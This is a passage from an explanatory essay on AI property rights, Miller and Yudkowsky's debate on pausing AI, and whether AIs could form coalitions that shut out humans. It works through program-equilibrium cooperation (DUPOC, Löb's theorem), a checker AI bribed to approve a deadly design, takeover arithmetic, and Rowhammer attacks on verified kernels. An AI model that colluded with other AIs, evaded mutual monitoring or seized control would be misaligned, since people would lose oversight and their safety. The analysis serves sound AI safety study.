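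They avoid arguing from AI welfare because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status and scientists disagree about what makes it conscious. They also doubt that humans would make sacrifices for AIs, given how humans treat farm animals. But they expect their proposal to benefit any AI that can be better or worse off, since it would let AIs choose what to pursue.

Like Miller and his co-authors, Salib and Goldstein expect self-interest to keep the peace among parties with different goals, and they compare AIs to corporations. They go further by specifying what courts should enforce and what the law should forbid. They model all AIs as a single player, whereas "Gaming the Future" relies on AIs to restrain one another. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labor loses its value to AIs, the situation Inheritance Day is meant to address.

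### Owners who do no work

Assadi thinks that AIs could have a reason to respect human property even then. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He thinks property is safe mainly because each owner fears a world where other owners' property can be taken. He estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they refrain mostly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

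His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of the seizures. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, and taking it from people who produced nothing might do much less damage.

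Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, made a similar objection. AIs could take property only from those who don't do useful work. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, as humans would be, so it will not want a rule that lets others destroy the useless. Filan pointed out that this argument requires AI progress to continue after humans have become obsolete, since an AI that expected always to be among the best would have nothing to fear. Assadi thought such an AI might still refrain from taking property, because the weaker AIs it employed could become afraid and refuse to work for the same wages.

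Filan then argued that a strong AI that destroyed weaker ones could run copies of itself on their computers, whereas Americans in the other states could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. The AI would therefore gain more from conquest than humans do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and both men left open how well that defense would work.

Assadi's argument also depends on AIs developing gradually. He accepts that a single AI that overtook everyone would not need property law, and that a group of AIs able to coordinate perfectly could drop humans from the system. He put the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI software at 5–10%. He expected a long period of cooperation partly because the best models of early January 2026 were so uneven that they could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. Models have improved a great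 deal since then, which weakens that part of his case.

He agrees with *Gaming the Future* that rules last because everyone expects everyone else to keep them. He goes further, proposing that AIs with lasting goals be able to refuse tasks, demand wages and own anything a human can own, except presumably other AIs. He also drops the assumption, central to Salib and Goldstein's argument, that AIs will want to hire people.

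A company has little reason to spend a fortune training an AI that keeps its wages. In an earlier interview with Salib, Filan had suggested that AI rights might be a hidden proposal to pause AI development. Assadi answers that companies would learn to build AIs that chose to pay them back, so rights would reward progress on alignment. If alignment proved too hard, fewer companies would build AIs, and he is content with that. He also suggests a compromise: the company would own a share of the AI's earnings.

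Filan replied that a company able to make an AI give up its wages could probably make it do anything else, in which case property rights would add little safety. Assadi agreed that these rights would be pointless if alignment were certain to last forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift as people copy and modify the AIs over the years, so property law would gradually replace alignment as what keeps humans safe.

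Until then, the AIs' own rights might not mean much. A right to property does little for an AI whose maker has trained it to hand everything over. Yet by the test in "Gaming the Future", that AI gives away its wages voluntarily, because the gift follows from its own internal logic.

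## The 2025 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Miller defended his approach against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the four-hour debate moderated by Peterson and released in September 2025. The Foresight Institute describes the two men as having similar long-term goals but opposite strategies. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans everyone from building superintelligent AI. Miller argued that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, which he sees as the greatest danger. The topics listed for the podcast version, Foresight Institute Radio's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, range from nuclear arms control to the security of memory chips.

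In the first hour, Miller and Yudkowsky discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. The game is relevant to Miller's claim that civilization is a superintelligence. By sharing their analysis, the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov still won.

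### Whether a pause would help

If every large laboratory obeyed a ban on the most advanced AI work but one government carried on in secret, that government would face no rival AIs when it finished. Enforcing the ban might also require an authority strong enough to overrule any country, and whoever captured that authority would have much of the power Miller fears.

The first risk depends on how easy it is to cheat. Peterson and colleagues discussed this for weapons in 2017, and gave monitored non-proliferation treaties part of the credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in battle since the Second World War. Satellites can see the installations that nuclear work needs. But a few people in a small laboratory could make biological weapons, and the illegal drug trade shows that large secret networks can survive heavy surveillance. Training the most advanced AIs currently takes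 enormous data centers, so for now a ban would be more like nuclear controls. It would become harder to enforce if better methods let a small group do the same work with less hardware.

In the 2017 paper, Peterson and colleagues also describe an automatic monitoring network that might reduce the second risk. It would reveal nothing to people unless it detected something they had agreed in advance to look for. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, started an early system of this kind called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A treaty could use such a network, but governments might again prefer a version with fewer limits.

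Yudkowsky supports a ban because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent AI that would leave anyone alive. He wrote in 2022 that he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and that existing methods were not on course to achieve even that. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expects nobody to survive the first serious failure with superintelligent AI. MIRI says in *the problem* (2025) that the main way to avoid a catastrophe is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Supporters of a treaty can share Miller's worry about power. *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, includes the question of why superintelligence would concentrate so much power in the hands of whoever controlled it.

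On Yudkowsky's view, a world with many superintelligent AIs would be as deadly as a world with one. If so, a pause that made a singleton more likely would add little danger. Miller's objection to a pause therefore depends on whether humans would be safer with many such AIs than with one.

### Whether AIs would leave humans out

Miller and Yudkowsky spent about half an hour on coalitions of AIs, including whether humans would have enough leverage to join one. Yudkowsky had set out his objection in 2022. If 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals shared the world with humanity, he expects they would cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The AIs could examine one another's code well enough to know who would keep a promise, but humans could not reason reliably about such code.

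He thinks the same ability would defeat attempts to make AIs police one another, which "Gaming the Future" relies on. In his example, people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that kills everyone.

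Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, once offered Yudkowsky the counterexample of prosecutors and defense lawyers, who share a jargon and deal with one another repeatedly but don't band together against the public, and the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo answered that they wouldn't want to, and that AIs could stop humans from building rivals without killing them. But lawyers have friends and relatives who are not lawyers, and AIs may have no such ties to humans.

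### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's claim has some mathematics behind it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting. This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a one-character difference would prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Yudkowsky and five co-authors designed programs that avoid this problem by proving things about what the other program will do.

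Those programs had unlimited computing time. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

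Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues put the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. The proof system can establish from the code alone that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

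CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, looks friendlier than DUPOC but does worse. By the same logic, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. Critch and colleagues suspected that DUPOC would take advantage of CUPOD but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. It also corrects one of the examples in the 2022 paper.

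DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that the other side will too. Critch and colleagues point out that a well-intentioned program gets no reward if its code is tangled. Humans are in a similar position. The introductory survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. An AI that followed DUPOC's rule would treat an honest person and a cheat alike, because it could not prove that either would cooperate. Humans could therefore lose out even if the AIs were not hostile to them.

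People might get around this by dealing through software that AIs can read. In the Foresight Institute chapter on AIs, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann imagine that Alice and Bob want to work together. Alice tells her AI agent to transfer her contribution as soon as Bob delivers his, if he does so by Friday. Bob gives his agent a matching instruction, and each can inspect the other's agent before agreeing. Miller and his coauthors see great promise in this but fear that AIs will make binding commitments that humans cannot match. Bob can verify that an agent holding Alice's money will pay him, but the agent gives him no proof that Alice won't vote next year to have his AI shut down.

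### How much AIs would need to know

Unlike DUPOC, today's AIs consist of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. The programmer George Hotz stressed this after his own debate with Yudkowsky. Writing as geohot in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he predicted that AIs would always be more like "inscrutable weight matrices" than formal systems. He did not think that superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

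Yudkowsky agrees that humans can't read these numbers, but he thinks AIs could coordinate by reasoning about what one another's code probably is. Critch and colleagues showed that cooperation does not require certainty. In one version of DUPOC, each program cooperates 90% of the time once it has proved that the other will cooperate at least 90% of the time. Both then cooperate in at least 80% of games. Yudkowsky has also suggested that AIs could jointly build a new system that they all trust, which would not require them to understand one another completely.

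Duclaux and colleagues examined cases between full knowledge and none. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. They also proved that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, and both players defect. They treat cooperation between the programs as a model of collusion, and conclude that it matters how much AIs can learn about one another. Restricting that knowledge would help keep AIs divided, as Miller wants, but it would also hinder agents like Alice's and Bob's, which people can trust only because they are open to inspection.

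The trade-or-seize example, in which trading forever was worth 20 to an AI and control of the world was worth 1,000, shows roughly how much AIs would have to trust one another to join a plot. If ten AIs have a 50% chance of seizing control and would share it equally, each can expect 50, so each does better by joining. Now suppose that one traitor would ruin the plot, and that each AI thinks every other member is 90% likely to stay loyal. The chance that all nine others stay loyal is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so joining is worth about 19, slightly less than trade. If each is 95% likely to stay loyal, joining is worth about 32. To make trade the better choice, the precautions against collusion that McCluskey favors would have to leave each AI thinking that every other member had at least about a 10% chance of being disloyal.

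Miller's best reply is the argument in the chapter on AIs that small players gain from keeping rules that everyone expects others to keep. If ten AIs rob humans for being weak, the weakest of the ten has reason to fear that it will be next. Assadi makes a similar argument about property. In the example, joining the plot is worth more than trade unless fighting among the winners destroys at least 60% of the prize. A war between superintelligent AIs could easily destroy that much.

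But AIs that can verify one another's promises could agree on the division beforehand and prove that none of them will reopen it. Their rule would protect everyone who can offer such a proof, which humans can't. Miller's reply therefore works best when AIs can't verify one another's promises, which is also when they would find it hardest to conspire.

The chapter gives another reason for hope. Most AIs today perform a particular service with limited time and resources, and the authors think it is at least possible that more advanced ones will remain separate specialists. An AI whose only goal is to finish its current task has little use for a tenth of the world.

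### Whether software can be secure against any attacker

AIs also have less reason to plot if they are unlikely to succeed. In the example, the ten AIs prefer trade if their chance of winning is below 20%, and secure computers could help keep it there. Peterson and colleagues expected advanced AIs to find weaknesses in other systems and invent attacks on them. They concluded that only rules enforced by other systems would limit what such AIs could do, and that this enforcement would be only as reliable as the computers it ran on.

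In the debate, Miller and Yudkowsky discussed seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the memory, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is unusually small, at roughly 10,000 lines of code, and follows object-capability rules. In 2009 researchers in Australia formally verified it, meaning they proved, with a computer checking every step, that the code meets its specification.

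The proof covers every possible input, including any that only a superintelligent attacker would think of. If its assumptions hold, no amount of intelligence will find an input that makes seL4 violate its specification, just as no amount will find two even numbers with an odd sum. This is what Miller and his co-authors mean by security that does not depend on the attacker's intelligence.

One of the assumptions is that the hardware behaves as the proof models it. In the model, a value in memory stays the same until a program writes over it. A real memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells packed closely in rows. A program that reads the same rows many thousands of times in a fraction of a second can disturb the charge in a neighboring row and change the bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can therefore alter another program's memory while reading only memory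 it has permission to read. In 2015, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to turn an ordinary program's limited permissions into control of a whole computer.

Rowhammer shows that a physical chip can violate a rule that holds in the mathematical model, though it does not refute the mathematics. Miller and Drexler's 1988 claim that a computer system can make theft impossible has the same limitation.

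Yudkowsky made a more general version of this point in 2022. A superintelligent AI might be unable to beat a human at tic-tac-toe, because the game is simple and the human knows all the rules. It would have a great advantage in any area whose rules humans only partly understand. Someone in the 13th century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out. Chips may hold similar surprises, and so may people. Peterson and colleagues list both hardware and users among the weak points of computer systems, but focus on operating systems as the easiest to attack. An AI could still persuade an employee to hand over a password, whatever has been proven about the kernel.

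Engineers can defend against an effect once they know about it. They can refresh memory more often or add error correction, although researchers have bypassed some Rowhammer defenses. They can also have many computers run the same program and compare the results, as blockchains do, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many machines at once. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible. That may be enough to deter one group of AIs, but if 100 groups each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%.

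Most of the world's software is also far less secure than seL4. Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure systems could grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They doubted that a disaster would speed this up, because frightened organizations would probably spend more on the familiar methods that had just failed. The labor required has been another obstacle, since verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years.

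AI may remove much of the cost of proving software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If he is right about the cost, much more software could be made secure, as Miller hopes. But existing software will stay open to attack until people replace it, so Miller's plan requires secure software to spread before AIs become strong enough to exploit what remains.

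Even complete success would make the problem of AI coalitions harder. AIs could use the same proof methods to check one another's promises, and computers that nobody can break into would also protect their agreements from human interference.
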